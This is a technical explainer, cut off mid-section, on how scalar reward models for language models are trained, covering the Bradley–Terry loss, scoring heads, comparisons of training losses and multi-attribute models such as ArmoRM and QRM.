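# Scalar reward models: how they are trained, what their scores measure and where they fail

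## What a scalar reward model is and what its number means

A reward model is a machine-learning model that estimates how good a response to a prompt is. It learns from examples of which responses people or other AI systems prefer. A scalar reward model returns its estimate as a single number and writes no text. Developers usually build one from a large language model, a neural network that has learned from huge amounts of writing to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). They replace the layer that makes the prediction with a scoring head, which is a small layer or network. The rest of the language model, called the backbone, processes the prompt and response together in one pass. The head then turns the backbone's last hidden state, an internal summary of the text, into a score such as 4.97.

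Several families of these models are free to download. Skywork released the Skywork-Reward models and the preference data used to train them. Yang Minghao, Qu Chao and Tan Xiaoyu of the company INF made INF-ORM, which has a 70-billion-parameter Llama backbone and a slightly larger scoring head than usual. QRM, published on the model-sharing site Hugging Face under the account name nicolinho, estimates a distribution of scores before returning a single score.

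### Quality that no rule can check

Some responses can be scored without a reward model. For example, a program can run tests on code or compare the answer to a sum with the known result. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that such rule-based checkers work only where someone can supply a correct answer or an exact specification. Neither is available for a letter of condolence, for example. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes the same difficulty in robotics. It is unclear how to define a well scrambled egg as a function of a robot's sensors, and a rough formula often leads to behaviour that fits the formula but doesn't satisfy the person who wrote it. People can still recognise a good result, so developers collect human judgements, fit a reward model that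 predicts them, and optimise against that model.

The judgements are usually comparisons, because people are bad at giving absolute scores. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found early on that their labellers struggled to make consistent fine distinctions when asked for such a score.

Food scientists faced this problem decades earlier. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model of paired comparisons in 1952, and Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, traced his interest in the subject to sensory tests, where no natural measuring scale exists. (Ernst Zermelo seems to have proposed the same formula first, for chess, in 1929.) One of the 1952 examples concerns roast pork from hogs on three diets. Two judges each compared every pair of diets five times. The first judge preferred the first diet in only one of its ten comparisons,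 while the second preferred it in seven. Pooled, the three diets won 8, 12 and 10 times out of 20, which suggests little difference between them. Putting the pooled results on a single scale of quality hides the judges' sharp disagreement about the first diet, and training a reward model on many people's pooled labels can hide disagreement in the same way.

Christiano and colleagues brought the method to modern neural networks. They showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a program playing Atari games or moving a simulated robot, and fitted a reward function to their choices. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. Ziegler and colleagues then applied the idea to GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. Their labellers picked the best of four texts, and the reward model was the language model with a new linear layer on top. For a task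 of writing in a given style, they tuned the model with 5,000 comparisons, and people preferred its text to the original model's 86% of the time. The method worked less well for summarizing articles, where models tuned with 60,000 comparisons mostly copied whole sentences, perhaps because some labellers used copying as a quick sign of accuracy.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) kept the linear scoring head, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) extended the approach from summaries to general requests. Labellers for the 2022 paper ranked between four and nine responses to each of some 33,000 prompts, and agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Reward models from the same project predicted the choices of the labellers they had learned from with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other labellers with 69.6%. A reward model of this kind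 learns from noisy labels, so accuracy well below 100% may be about as good as those labels allow.

### The Bradley–Terry model and its loss

The training data consists of preference pairs. Each pair holds one prompt $x$ and two responses, one labelled chosen ($y_c$) and the other rejected ($y_r$). The Bradley–Terry model gives every item a positive strength $p$ and sets the probability that item $i$ beats item $j$ at $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. An item with three times the strength of its rival wins three times out of four. If one writes each strength as $p = e^{r}$, where $r$ is the reward model's score and can be any number, the formula becomes

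$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)}+e^{r(x,y_r)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Its input is the score difference, the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. Equal scores give a probability of one half. The score difference is the natural logarithm of the odds, so each extra point multiplies the odds in favour of the higher-scoring response by about 2.7.

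Training adjusts the backbone and the head so that the labels people actually gave become as probable as possible. In practice this means minimising, on average over all pairs, the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big).$$

A pair with equal scores has a loss of 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 if the chosen response is two points ahead and rises to 2.13 if it is two points behind. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives the strength of the correction as one minus the predicted probability, which is 0.12 when the chosen response is two points ahead, 0.5 for a tie and 0.88 when it is two points behind. The corrections are therefore largest for pairs the model has not yet separated. The loss never reaches zero, and it always falls a little further as the chosen response's lead grows. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that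 developers commonly go through the data only once, to avoid overfitting.

This makes reward modelling a classification problem. For each pair of responses, the model predicts which one the labeller preferred, and it is trained with the standard loss for a two-way classifier. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. Labellers never assign scores, so the network learns whatever scores let it predict their comparisons correctly.

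The classical Bradley-Terry model needs many matches per player. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts reward modelling with a public chatbot contest in which 130 models were compared 1.7 million times. In reward modelling, each response is typically compared with one other response, once, which is too little data to estimate a separate strength for each response. The reward model can still score them because its backbone represents similar texts in similar ways, so a comparison between two texts also carries information about others, including texts that no labeller has seen.

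The model also makes assumptions about people. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four: preferences are transitive, a single number determines them, only the difference between scores matters, and comparisons do not depend on who makes them. The pork judges violate the last assumption. Sun and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that every response has one true value, that each annotator adds a personal bias, and that the difference between two biases follows a logistic distribution. If that difference follows a normal distribution instead, the result is a slightly different formula, Thurstone's model of 1927. Christiano and colleagues further corrected the model by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, because human error does not vanish even when one option is far better.

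Researchers still use the method despite these objections. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (October 2026) treats it as the standard design, and *Patterning in Practice* (2026), a study of how to remove biases from reward models, trains a Bradley–Terry model on Skywork's data.

### A worked example

The model card for INF-ORM, infly's *INF Outcome Reward Model*, demonstrates the model on two responses to an arithmetic problem. Tom has 20 oranges, gives 5 to his friend Lisa, buys 3 more, and divides what he has equally among himself and his 4 friends. How many does each person get? Both responses correctly calculate that Tom has 18 oranges to divide. The first divides by five and answers 3.6. The second mistakenly leaves Tom out, divides by four and answers 4.5. The responses are otherwise almost word for word the same.

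INF-ORM scores the correct response 4.96875 and the wrong one 2.890625. The score difference is 2.078, and

$$\sigma(2.078) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2.078}} \approx 0.89.$$

On the Bradley–Terry reading, then, a judge would pick the correct response about 89% of the time, or at odds of eight to one. The 89% is a probability of preference, which is easy to mistake for the probability that the answer is right. A rule-based checker with access to the answer would pass one response and fail the other. No one has checked the 89% against real judges, and the Bradley–Terry reading is only approximate because INF's developers weighted each pair in the loss by how strong the preference was. The scores' later decimal places mean little because the demonstration runs in a 16-bit number format in which scores between 4 and 8 can change only in steps of about 0.03.

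### Why scores do not carry over from one prompt to another

The number 4.97 has no meaning by itself. Let $C(x)$ be any quantity that depends on the prompt alone, and add it to every score for that prompt, so that $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + C(x)$. Then

$$r'(x,y_c) - r'(x,y_r) = r(x,y_c) + C(x) - r(x,y_r) - C(x) = r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r).$$

Adding a constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt changes neither the preference probabilities nor the loss, because the constant cancels. Adding 100 to both scores for the oranges prompt gives 104.97 and 102.89, and the preference probability is still 0.89. The constant can be different for every prompt, so a poem that scores 3.5 on another prompt is not necessarily better than the wrong sum or worse than the right one. NVIDIA gives the same warning on the model card for *Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward*: a higher score means higher quality only among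 responses to the same prompt.

The comparisons in the usual training data don't constrain the offset a trained network settles on for each prompt, though the offsets may be sensible. This causes trouble when developers combine several reward models and take, say, the lowest score as a cautious estimate, because that score may come from the model that happens to have the lowest offset. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) adds a small penalty on the square of the sum of the two scores in each compared pair, which pulls each pair towards a common centre. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* makes a cruder adjustment, shifting all scores by a single amount so that human-written demonstrations average zero. This sets the general level of the scores but leaves the differences between prompts unchanged.

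Another remedy would be to have labellers compare responses to different prompts. The two prompts' offsets would then no longer cancel, so the labels would constrain them. Sun and colleagues see no inherent advantage in the usual practice of comparing responses to the same prompt, and their theoretical analysis favours comparisons across prompts.

### What developers do with the score

The simpler use is best-of-N. A language model writes N responses to the same prompt, the reward model scores each, and the system returns the one with the highest score. The language model does not change. Only the order of the scores matters, so adding a constant to every score or multiplying every score by the same positive number has no effect on which response the system returns.

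Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, uses the score to change the language model. The model in training, called the policy, writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The danger is that the policy drifts towards kinds of text on which the reward model has never had to be right. Ziegler and colleagues therefore optimised a modified reward,

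$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model it started from, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a response that has become ten times as likely as it was at the start loses 0.23 points. Averaged over the policy's responses, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, which is why the literature speaks of a KL penalty. An offset per prompt is still harmless, since it raises every response to that prompt equally. A stretch of the scale is not. Doubling all the scores has the same effect on the best policy as halving $\beta$. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model needs only to put responses in the right order, and that holds for best-of-N more fully than for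 RLHF, where the size of the gaps decides how much drift a better score can buy.

### Rewards without a scoring head

A generative reward model keeps the layer that predicts tokens and writes its judgement as text, from which a program extracts a score or a choice. *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines a version that receives a prompt and two responses and generates a passage containing a verdict. The model is trained to make the verdict match the label as often as possible. An ordinary chat model can also judge responses if given suitable instructions, without further training, though not always consistently. A written judgement gives readers more to inspect than a bare score but takes longer to produce.

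The other alternative does away with the separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy straight on the preference pairs, and it rests on a piece of algebra about the penalised reward above. The policy that maximises that reward gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving for the score gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x),$$

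where $\pi^*$ is that best policy and $Z(x)$ is the sum that makes its probabilities add up to one. The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula just as $C(x)$ did. What remains is the implicit reward, $\beta$ times the logarithm of how much likelier the response has become. DPO puts this quantity into the Bradley–Terry loss where a scoring head's output would go, and after training it can serve as a score for new responses. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, name two weaknesses. The best policy is unknown, so the current one has to stand in for it, and the score then mixes quality with that policy's own habits of phrasing. The score also depends on the reference model, and it can give heavy credit to unimportant tokens while neglecting the ones that matter.

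## Choosing the scoring head and the training loss

A developer who trains a separate reward model has to choose a scoring head and a training loss. Most published models use a single linear layer for the head and the Bradley–Terry loss for training. Attempts to improve on either have usually produced small gains that are hard to distinguish from chance.

### From a conversation to a score

A program first formats the conversation with the backbone's chat template, which marks who is speaking and where each turn ends. It then splits the text into tokens and passes them through the backbone, which computes a hidden state for each one. In INF-ORM's 70-billion-parameter backbone, each hidden state is a list of 8,192 numbers. The head takes the last token's hidden state as its input because a hidden state depends only on its own token and the ones before it, so only the last can reflect the whole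 response. NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) also uses the hidden state of the token that ends the response.

Averaging the hidden states of all tokens works about as well as using only the last token's. *You Only Judge Once* (2026), which describes a reward model for images and text, reports an average accuracy on six benchmarks of 64.8% with the last token and 64.6% with averaging.

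Finding the last token takes some care because programs usually score several conversations at once and fill up the shorter ones with meaningless padding tokens. The code that infly published for INF-ORM looks for the first padding token and takes the token before it as the last one. If a user sets the padding token to the marker that ends each turn, the first match is at the end of an earlier turn, before the response begins. Different responses to the same prompt then get the same score, because the tokens up to that point are identical.

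Leaving out the chat template causes a less obvious error. The last token may then be a full stop, although the head was trained on end-of-turn markers. The program still returns a normal-looking score, without warning the user that training included no inputs of this kind. If only one of two responses lacks the template, part of the score difference comes from the formatting.

### One layer or two

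The usual head is a single linear layer. It multiplies each number in the hidden state $h$ by a learned weight and adds up the results:

$$r = w\cdot h + b.$$

The constant $b$ cancels in every score difference. For an 8,192-number hidden state, this head has 8,193 adjustable parameters. INF-ORM's head has a second layer:

$$r = v\cdot \max(0,\; Wh + a) + b.$$

Multiplying the hidden state by the matrix $W$ gives 8,192 new numbers. ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, and a final linear layer takes a weighted sum of the result. This head has about 67 million parameters, roughly a thousandth of the whole model. It can respond to combinations of features that a single weighted sum of the hidden state cannot express. How much this helps is unclear, because training also adjusts the backbone, which can learn to produce a last hidden state for which a weighted sum is enough.

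Two papers tested the head on its own, both in models that also handle images, and got different results for a single linear layer. *BaseReward* (2025) reports that it did worst, and that two layers with SiLU, a smoother alternative to ReLU, did best. *You Only Judge Once* also found SiLU best, at 64.8%, but the linear head scored 64.0%, the same as the two-layer ReLU head that INF chose. A two-layer head with tanh scored only 60.5%, so a second layer can make the model worse if the function between the layers is a poor choice.

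### How the loss changes the network

Write $d$ for the score difference, $r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)$. The Bradley–Terry loss and its derivative are

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(d) = \log(1+e^{-d}), \qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial d} = -\frac{e^{-d}}{1+e^{-d}} = -\big(1-\sigma(d)\big).$$

This derivative sets the strength of the correction, which is one minus the predicted probability. Training moves against the derivative, so each step pushes the chosen response's score up and the rejected response's score down equally hard. Pairs that the model already orders confidently have almost no further effect. When the chosen response leads by five points, the strength is only 0.0067, and it takes about 130 such pairs to match the strength of one pair that the model has in the wrong order by two points. A pair in the wrong order by five points has a strength of 0.993, close to the maximum of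 one, which helps correct the model's mistakes but also makes it learn strongly from wrong labels.

The score difference is only part of what determines the size of an update. With a linear head, $d = w\cdot(h_c-h_r)$, where $h_c$ and $h_r$ are the hidden states of the two responses, and the gradient for the head's weights is

$$\nabla_w\mathcal{L} = -\big(1-\sigma(d)\big)\,(h_c-h_r).$$

Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Distance Distracts* that, because of the second factor, the update is small when two responses have nearly the same hidden state, even if the model has ranked them wrongly. For the backbone's weights they derive only an upper limit of the same form, which assumes that the backbone's output changes smoothly, so they also measured the effect. Among pairs with nearly equal score differences, the gradient still grew with the distance between the hidden states.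 Pairs that test reasoning, where one wrong step can spoil an otherwise identical answer, had the smallest distances and gradients.

Their remedy, NormBT, divides each pair's loss by the distance between the two responses' hidden states and multiplies the result by a running average of that distance. They tested it with two small backbones, of two and three billion parameters, and two training sets. Across all four combinations of backbone and training set, average accuracy on RewardBench, a widely used benchmark of preference pairs, rose by 1.2 to 1.7 points, and accuracy on reasoning pairs rose by 3.3 to 7.6 points. Without the running average, one model's overall accuracy dropped from 73.6% to 67.8%, below the 72.3% it reached with the ordinary loss.

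### Eight losses on one model

*Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared eight losses by training Google's Gemma-2-27B with each on the same roughly 80,000 preference pairs. The table gives each loss's average RewardBench score and its score in the Chat category, where the losses differed most. In the formulas, $m$, $T$ and $\gamma$ are constants that the developer sets.

| Loss | Formula or main change | Average | Chat |
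|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | $-\log\sigma(d)$ | 93.8 | 95.8 |
| Bradley–Terry with temperature | $-\log\sigma(d/T)$ | 93.7 | 94.3 |
| Focal | $-(1-\sigma(d))^{\gamma}\log\sigma(d)$ | 93.6 | 94.3 |
| Focal with penalty | shrinks the loss only for correctly ordered pairs | 93.4 | 93.9 |
| Hinge | $\max(0,\,m-d)$ | 93.3 | 94.1 |
| Tempered logarithm | replaces the logarithm with a power | 92.9 | 96.4 |
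| Margin mean squared error | $(d-m)^2$ | 92.3 | 90.2 |
| Separate cross-entropy | $-\log\sigma(r_c)-\log(1-\sigma(r_r))$ | 87.6 | 74.9 |

Some of the near-ties are unsurprising. Dividing the score difference by a temperature changes little, because the network can make its scores larger to compensate. The focal loss reduces the influence of easy pairs, which the Bradley–Terry loss already does.

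The two lowest-scoring losses have clearer defects. Margin mean squared error penalises leads larger than $m$ as well as smaller ones, so it pushes every pair towards a gap of exactly $m$. Three responses ranked by quality cannot all be $m$ apart, because if the first beats the second by $m$ and the second beats the third by $m$, the first beats the third by $2m$.

Liu and colleagues leave the reasons for their results to later research, but separate cross-entropy may have done so badly because it judges each response on its own, pushing every chosen response above zero and every rejected one below zero. The labels only record which of two responses is better. Suppose both are good and score 5 and 3. The Bradley–Terry loss is only 0.13, because the order is right. The separate loss is 3.06, nearly all of it because the second response has a positive score, and training pushes that score down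 hard. If the same response had been paired with a worse one, training would have pushed its score up. Adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt also changes the separate loss, but not the Bradley–Terry loss. The damage was greatest in Chat. In Safety, where many pairs set a refusal against a harmful answer, separate cross-entropy had the highest score of the eight losses, 94.0, perhaps because whether a response is good or bad depends less there on what it is compared with.

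How large does a gap have to be before it means something? RewardBench has 2,985 pairs. For a model with 93.8% accuracy, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.938\times0.062}{2985}} \approx 0.0044,$$

or 0.44 percentage points. Two models whose mistakes were unrelated would have to differ by about 1.2 points for chance to become an unlikely explanation at the usual 95% level. Models with the same backbone and training data make many of the same mistakes, which makes smaller gaps meaningful. If two of them disagree on 4% of the pairs, about 0.7 points is enough. (These are rough figures, since RewardBench gives equal weight to four categories of unequal size.) The first five losses in the table lie within 0.5 points of one another, so the benchmark cannot rank them. The tempered logarithm is a borderline case, and the last two losses are probably worse. This calculation also leaves out the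 luck of a particular training run. Liu and colleagues call the Bradley–Terry loss the best overall, but their results support a weaker conclusion, that none of the seven alternatives brought a measurable improvement. When they later removed training prompts that overlapped with the benchmark and trained the model again, its score rose from 93.8 to 94.3, which is as large as the whole spread among those five losses.

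### Using the strength of a preference

The losses in Skywork's comparison use only the direction of each preference. Some datasets also record its strength, for example whether a response is slightly better, better or much better than the other. Developers can use this information in two main ways. The scaled loss multiplies a pair's loss by a weight $m$, while the margin loss subtracts $m$ from the score difference:

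$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{scaled}} = -m\log\sigma(d), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = -\log\sigma(d-m).$$

At a score difference of 1, the ordinary loss is 0.313. A weight of 10 makes it 3.13 and raises the strength of the correction from 0.27 to 2.7, as if the pair appeared ten times in the data. The margin loss sets a target for the gap instead. Wang and colleagues compare the two for a pair whose strength is 3:

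| Loss | $d=3$ | $d=1$ | $d=-1$ | $d=-3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.05 | 0.31 | 1.31 | 3.05 |
| Margin, $m=3$ | 0.69 | 2.13 | 4.02 | 6.00 |
| Scaled, $m=3$ | 0.15 | 0.94 | 3.94 | 9.15 |

The margin loss treats a correct lead of three points like a tie and keeps pushing the scores apart. The scaled loss is small once the order is clearly right, and largest for a serious mistake. Wang and colleagues worry that high losses on correctly ordered pairs could lead the model away from correct predictions. The update still moves that pair's scores in the right direction, so any harm would have to come from its effect on other pairs. Wang and colleagues also expect scaling to reduce the influence of labelling errors, since people are less likely to choose the wrong response when one is much better.

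Weights change what the scores mean. Suppose one annotator finds response A much better than B, and another finds B slightly better than A. With equal weights, the loss is lowest when the two responses have equal scores. With a weight of 10 on the strong preference and 1 on the slight one, it is lowest when A's score is higher by $\log 10$, or about 2.3 points. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that gap would mean that ten out of eleven judges prefer A.

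Experiments don't show a consistent winner. Xie and colleagues compared both methods with the ordinary loss on their two small backbones. The margin loss lowered the RewardBench average by about one point on both, while the scaled loss raised it by 0.3 points on one and lowered it by 0.4 on the other. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained three backbones of seven or eight billion parameters on two datasets. The scaled loss beat the margin loss in five of the six combinations on RewardBench, but the margin loss did better in four of the six on RM-Bench, a benchmark of subtler differences.

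Afsharrad and colleagues object that developers choose the weights and margins by hand, without a theory of how people grade preferences. Their alternative learns a series of thresholds $\zeta$ along the scale of score differences. For a response that is better by level $z$, the probability of that label is

$$P(z) = \sigma(\zeta_{z+1}-d)-\sigma(\zeta_z-d),$$

so "slightly better" is most likely when the score difference falls between the two thresholds for that label. The version that uses the same thresholds in both directions had the highest average in seven of the twelve comparisons. It also predicted the strength labels better. On 448 new pairs it was within one level 72.5% of the time, against 48.7% for a margin-trained model with thresholds fitted afterwards.

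### Ratings and comparisons of the same responses

Reward models can also be trained on ratings, using regression. Annotators rate each response separately, and the model learns to predict the rating by minimising the squared error. This resembles the separate cross-entropy loss that did badly at Skywork, but ratings allow two good responses to both get the top label, whereas a preference pair forces one of them to be labelled as rejected.

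Earlier comparisons of training on ratings and training on preferences used different data for each. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA collected both kinds of label for the same prompts and responses. Annotators rated each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other qualities, then chose the better response in each pair and said how much better it was. After the researchers removed pairs on which annotators disagreed too much or showed no clear preference, 6,766 remained for training. All the models used a Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct backbone with a linear head.

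| Training | Started from the chat model | Started from the helpfulness model |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0 | – |
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin Bradley–Terry | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled Bradley–Terry | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The best version of each approach scored about the same on RewardBench, 93.0 for regression and 92.7 for the scaled loss. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the labels matters less than whether the loss uses all the information in them.

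They then combined the approaches by training first on helpfulness ratings and afterwards on preference pairs with the scaled loss, which raised the score to 93.7. The reverse order gave only 92.2. They think this is because Bradley–Terry scores range from about −35 to 5, so a model trained this way starts regression with very large errors on a scale from 0 to 4. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that the two approaches complement each other because a model with small errors on individual scores cannot often put pairs in the wrong order.

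The comparisons added information that the ratings lacked. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still agreed on a preference 45.5% of the time. Training the second stage only on pairs derived from the ratings gave a score of 92.9, no better than the regression model had reached without that stage.

A last step raised the RewardBench score from 93.7 to 94.1. The team took the change in the model's weights between the first and second stages and extended it in the same direction, using an extrapolation factor of 1.52 chosen after trying 29 values in two rounds of search. For the models in the comparison, they also saved several checkpoints and reported the one that scored highest. Because they selected the best of so many attempts, some of the 0.4-point gain may be luck.

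### INF-ORM's recipe

INF's developers used the scaled loss on the cleaned version of Skywork's preference pairs, which had no strength labels. To add them, they had OpenAI's GPT-4o judge whether each chosen response was slightly better, better or much better than the rejected one. They first gave these labels weights of 1, 2 and 3, then changed the weights to 1, 3 and 10 to widen the gaps. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) later used the same 1, 3 and 10 in a comparison. *AdaJudge* (2026) instead took the square root of the strength, which narrows the gaps.

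Large weights could help when two answers look alike but a small difference decides which is better, as in the oranges problem. NVIDIA told annotators to choose "much better" whenever one answer was correct and the other was not. If GPT-4o graded the same way, the weight of 10 would partly offset the small updates that such pairs otherwise produce. But INF's rules for GPT-4o only name the three grades, so it is uncertain how GPT-4o graded these pairs.

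The other changes were the two-layer head and a merger of two trained models. To merge them, the developers averaged the two values of every weight in the network. The result is a single model that costs no more to run than either of the originals, whereas averaging the scores of two models would mean running both. This generally works only if the models have stayed similar enough for corresponding weights to do similar jobs, as they often do after training from the same backbone. The two models scored 94.3 and 94.4 on RewardBench, and the merged model scored 95.1, which put it first on the leaderboard in December 2024. (The second model's four category scores actually average 94.6, so the gain may be slightly smaller.)

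Only the merger has before-and-after figures. infly's model card says that widening the weights improved performance but doesn't say by how much, and it doesn't compare the new head with a linear one or the weighted loss with the ordinary one. Skywork's own 27-billion-parameter model, trained on the same pairs with the ordinary loss and a simpler head, scored 94.3. Before the merger, INF's 70-billion-parameter models were level with it or barely ahead, despite their larger backbone, weighted loss and bigger head, so almost all of INF-ORM's lead on this benchmark came from the merger.

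### Altered losses on a wider set of benchmarks

A loss that does well on RewardBench may do less well elsewhere. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared their earlier 27-billion-parameter model with variants that other developers had derived from it, using seven benchmarks including RewardBench. None of the variants with altered losses beat the original's average of 71.2. LDL-Reward averaged 71.0, a difference too small to mean much, and QRM-Gemma, which predicts a distribution of scores, averaged 65.0. On RewardBench alone, however, LDL-Reward scored 95.0 and QRM-Gemma 94.4, compared with 94.3 for the original.

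Liu and colleagues limit this finding to the one series of models and say it does not apply to every modification. INF-ORM, which has a weighted loss and a two-layer head, averaged 73.8 on the same benchmarks, but its backbone is more than twice as large, so that result does not show whether the loss or the head helped.

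## Predicting attributes or a distribution before giving one score

A single score doesn't show whether a response is accurate but tedious or safe but useless, or whether the people who judged it agreed. The NVIDIA annotators from the previous section often disagreed. Their raw preference labels had a weighted kappa of 0.489, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues raised this to 0.878 by discarding outlying labels and disputed pairs. This gives the model cleaner labels but removes most of the evidence that people disagreed.

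Some developers therefore train a model to predict several numbers and then combine them into one score. The simplest method, multi-attribute regression, is the regression on ratings from the previous section, except that the linear layer has one output for each rated quality, or attribute, such as helpfulness or verbosity. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) points out that ratings also hold information that preference pairs lose. Two responses rated 5 and 1 produce the same preference label as two rated 3 and 2.

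### ArmoRM: 19 attributes and a gating network

Wang, Xiong and colleagues built ArmoRM, which predicts 19 attributes. They started with an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that several of them, working with others, had already trained as a Bradley–Terry reward model. They froze this backbone, saved its last hidden state for each response, and trained a linear layer on a CPU to predict the attributes from these states.

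The ratings came from eight datasets and were rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Human annotators rated five attributes of general quality, and GPT-4 rated another five. Five more attributes concern code, and one records whether a response is safe. The other three are overall scores, each from a different dataset. Helpfulness appears twice because the human annotators and GPT-4 followed different rubrics. No response has ratings for all 19 attributes, so the loss skips the missing ratings.

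A second small network, the gating network, sets the weight of each attribute. Its input is the backbone's hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the response begins, and its output is 19 non-negative weights that sum to one. Suppose response A scores 0.9 for correctness and 0.6 for safety, while response B scores 0.6 and 0.9. On a maths prompt, the weights might be 0.8 for correctness and 0.2 for safety, which would give A a total of 0.84 and B 0.66. On a prompt that invites dangerous advice, the weights might be reversed, which would give B 0.84 and A 0.66.

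Most of the attributes rise with length, so any weighted average of them would favour long responses. ArmoRM subtracts a multiple of the verbosity score from each attribute before combining them:

$$R(x,y)=\sum_{m=1}^{19} g_m(x)\,\big(r_m(x,y)-\lambda_m\, r_{\text{verbose}}(x,y)\big).$$

Here $g_m$ is the weight of attribute $m$, and $\lambda_m$ is a constant that makes the adjusted attribute uncorrelated with verbosity across one reference dataset. The correction therefore works on average for that dataset but may be too strong or too weak on other prompts.

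The gating network learns from preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss, while the backbone and the attribute layer stay fixed. Because the attributes run from 0 to 1, the score differences are small. The loss therefore multiplies them by a learned factor that starts at 100. With a factor of 100, a difference of 0.02 corresponds to a preference probability of 0.88. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for examining reward models, reports typical differences of 0.02 to 0.10 for ArmoRM and 4 to 10 for a Skywork model. A developer who swaps one for the other in RLHF has to adjust the KL penalty to match the new scale.

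For any single prompt, ArmoRM is still a linear head, because its score is a weighted sum of attribute scores that are themselves weighted sums of the last hidden state's components. The gating network changes the attribute weights from prompt to prompt, but it can't recover a difference between two responses that the frozen backbone doesn't represent.

### QRM: a range of values for each attribute

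*Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) introduces the Quantile Reward Model (QRM), which uses the same frozen backbone and 19 attributes but predicts 19 quantiles for each attribute instead of a single value. The quantile levels run from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. The 0.25 quantile, for example, is the value that a quarter of the ratings should fall below. Each quantile of each attribute has its own linear layer, for a total of 361.

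For a rating $l$, a prediction $q$ and a level $\tau$, the quantile loss is

$$\ell_\tau(l,q)=\begin{cases}\tau\,(l-q) & \text{if } l\ge q,\\ (1-\tau)\,(q-l) & \text{if } l<q.\end{cases}$$

At a quantile level of 0.9, the loss penalizes predicting too low nine times as heavily as predicting too high by the same amount, so training raises the prediction until only about a tenth of the ratings lie above it.

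Suppose ten responses have almost the same hidden state, and annotators rated six of them 0 and four of them 1. Ordinary regression would predict the mean, 0.4, which nobody gave. For a prediction $q$ between 0 and 1, the total loss at the 0.25 level is

$$6\times0.75\,q+4\times0.25\,(1-q)=1+3.5q,$$

which is lowest at $q=0$. At the 0.75 level it is

$$6\times0.25\,q+4\times0.75\,(1-q)=3-1.5q,$$

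which is lowest at $q=1$. All quantiles below 0.6 come out at 0 and all those above it at 1, so together they preserve the split.

The cause of the split is less clear. Dorka wants the spread to represent differences in people's values that better data or a better model could not remove. But the four highly rated responses may have been better in a way that the frozen backbone did not capture, in which case QRM would predict the same spread. Some of the ratings come from GPT-4 alone, so their spread can't reflect disagreement among people. Dorka leaves training on annotators' raw, conflicting labels to future work.

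In a second stage, QRM trains a gating network much like ArmoRM's. The network takes only the prompt as input, weights the attributes, and combines their quantiles into a final set of 19. QRM uses the expected value of this distribution, roughly the average of its quantiles, in the Bradley–Terry loss during training and as the score afterwards.

### Why the final distribution can lose a conflict

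QRM combines the attributes separately at each quantile level:

$$Q_{\text{final}}(\tau)=\sum_m g_m\,Q_m(\tau).$$

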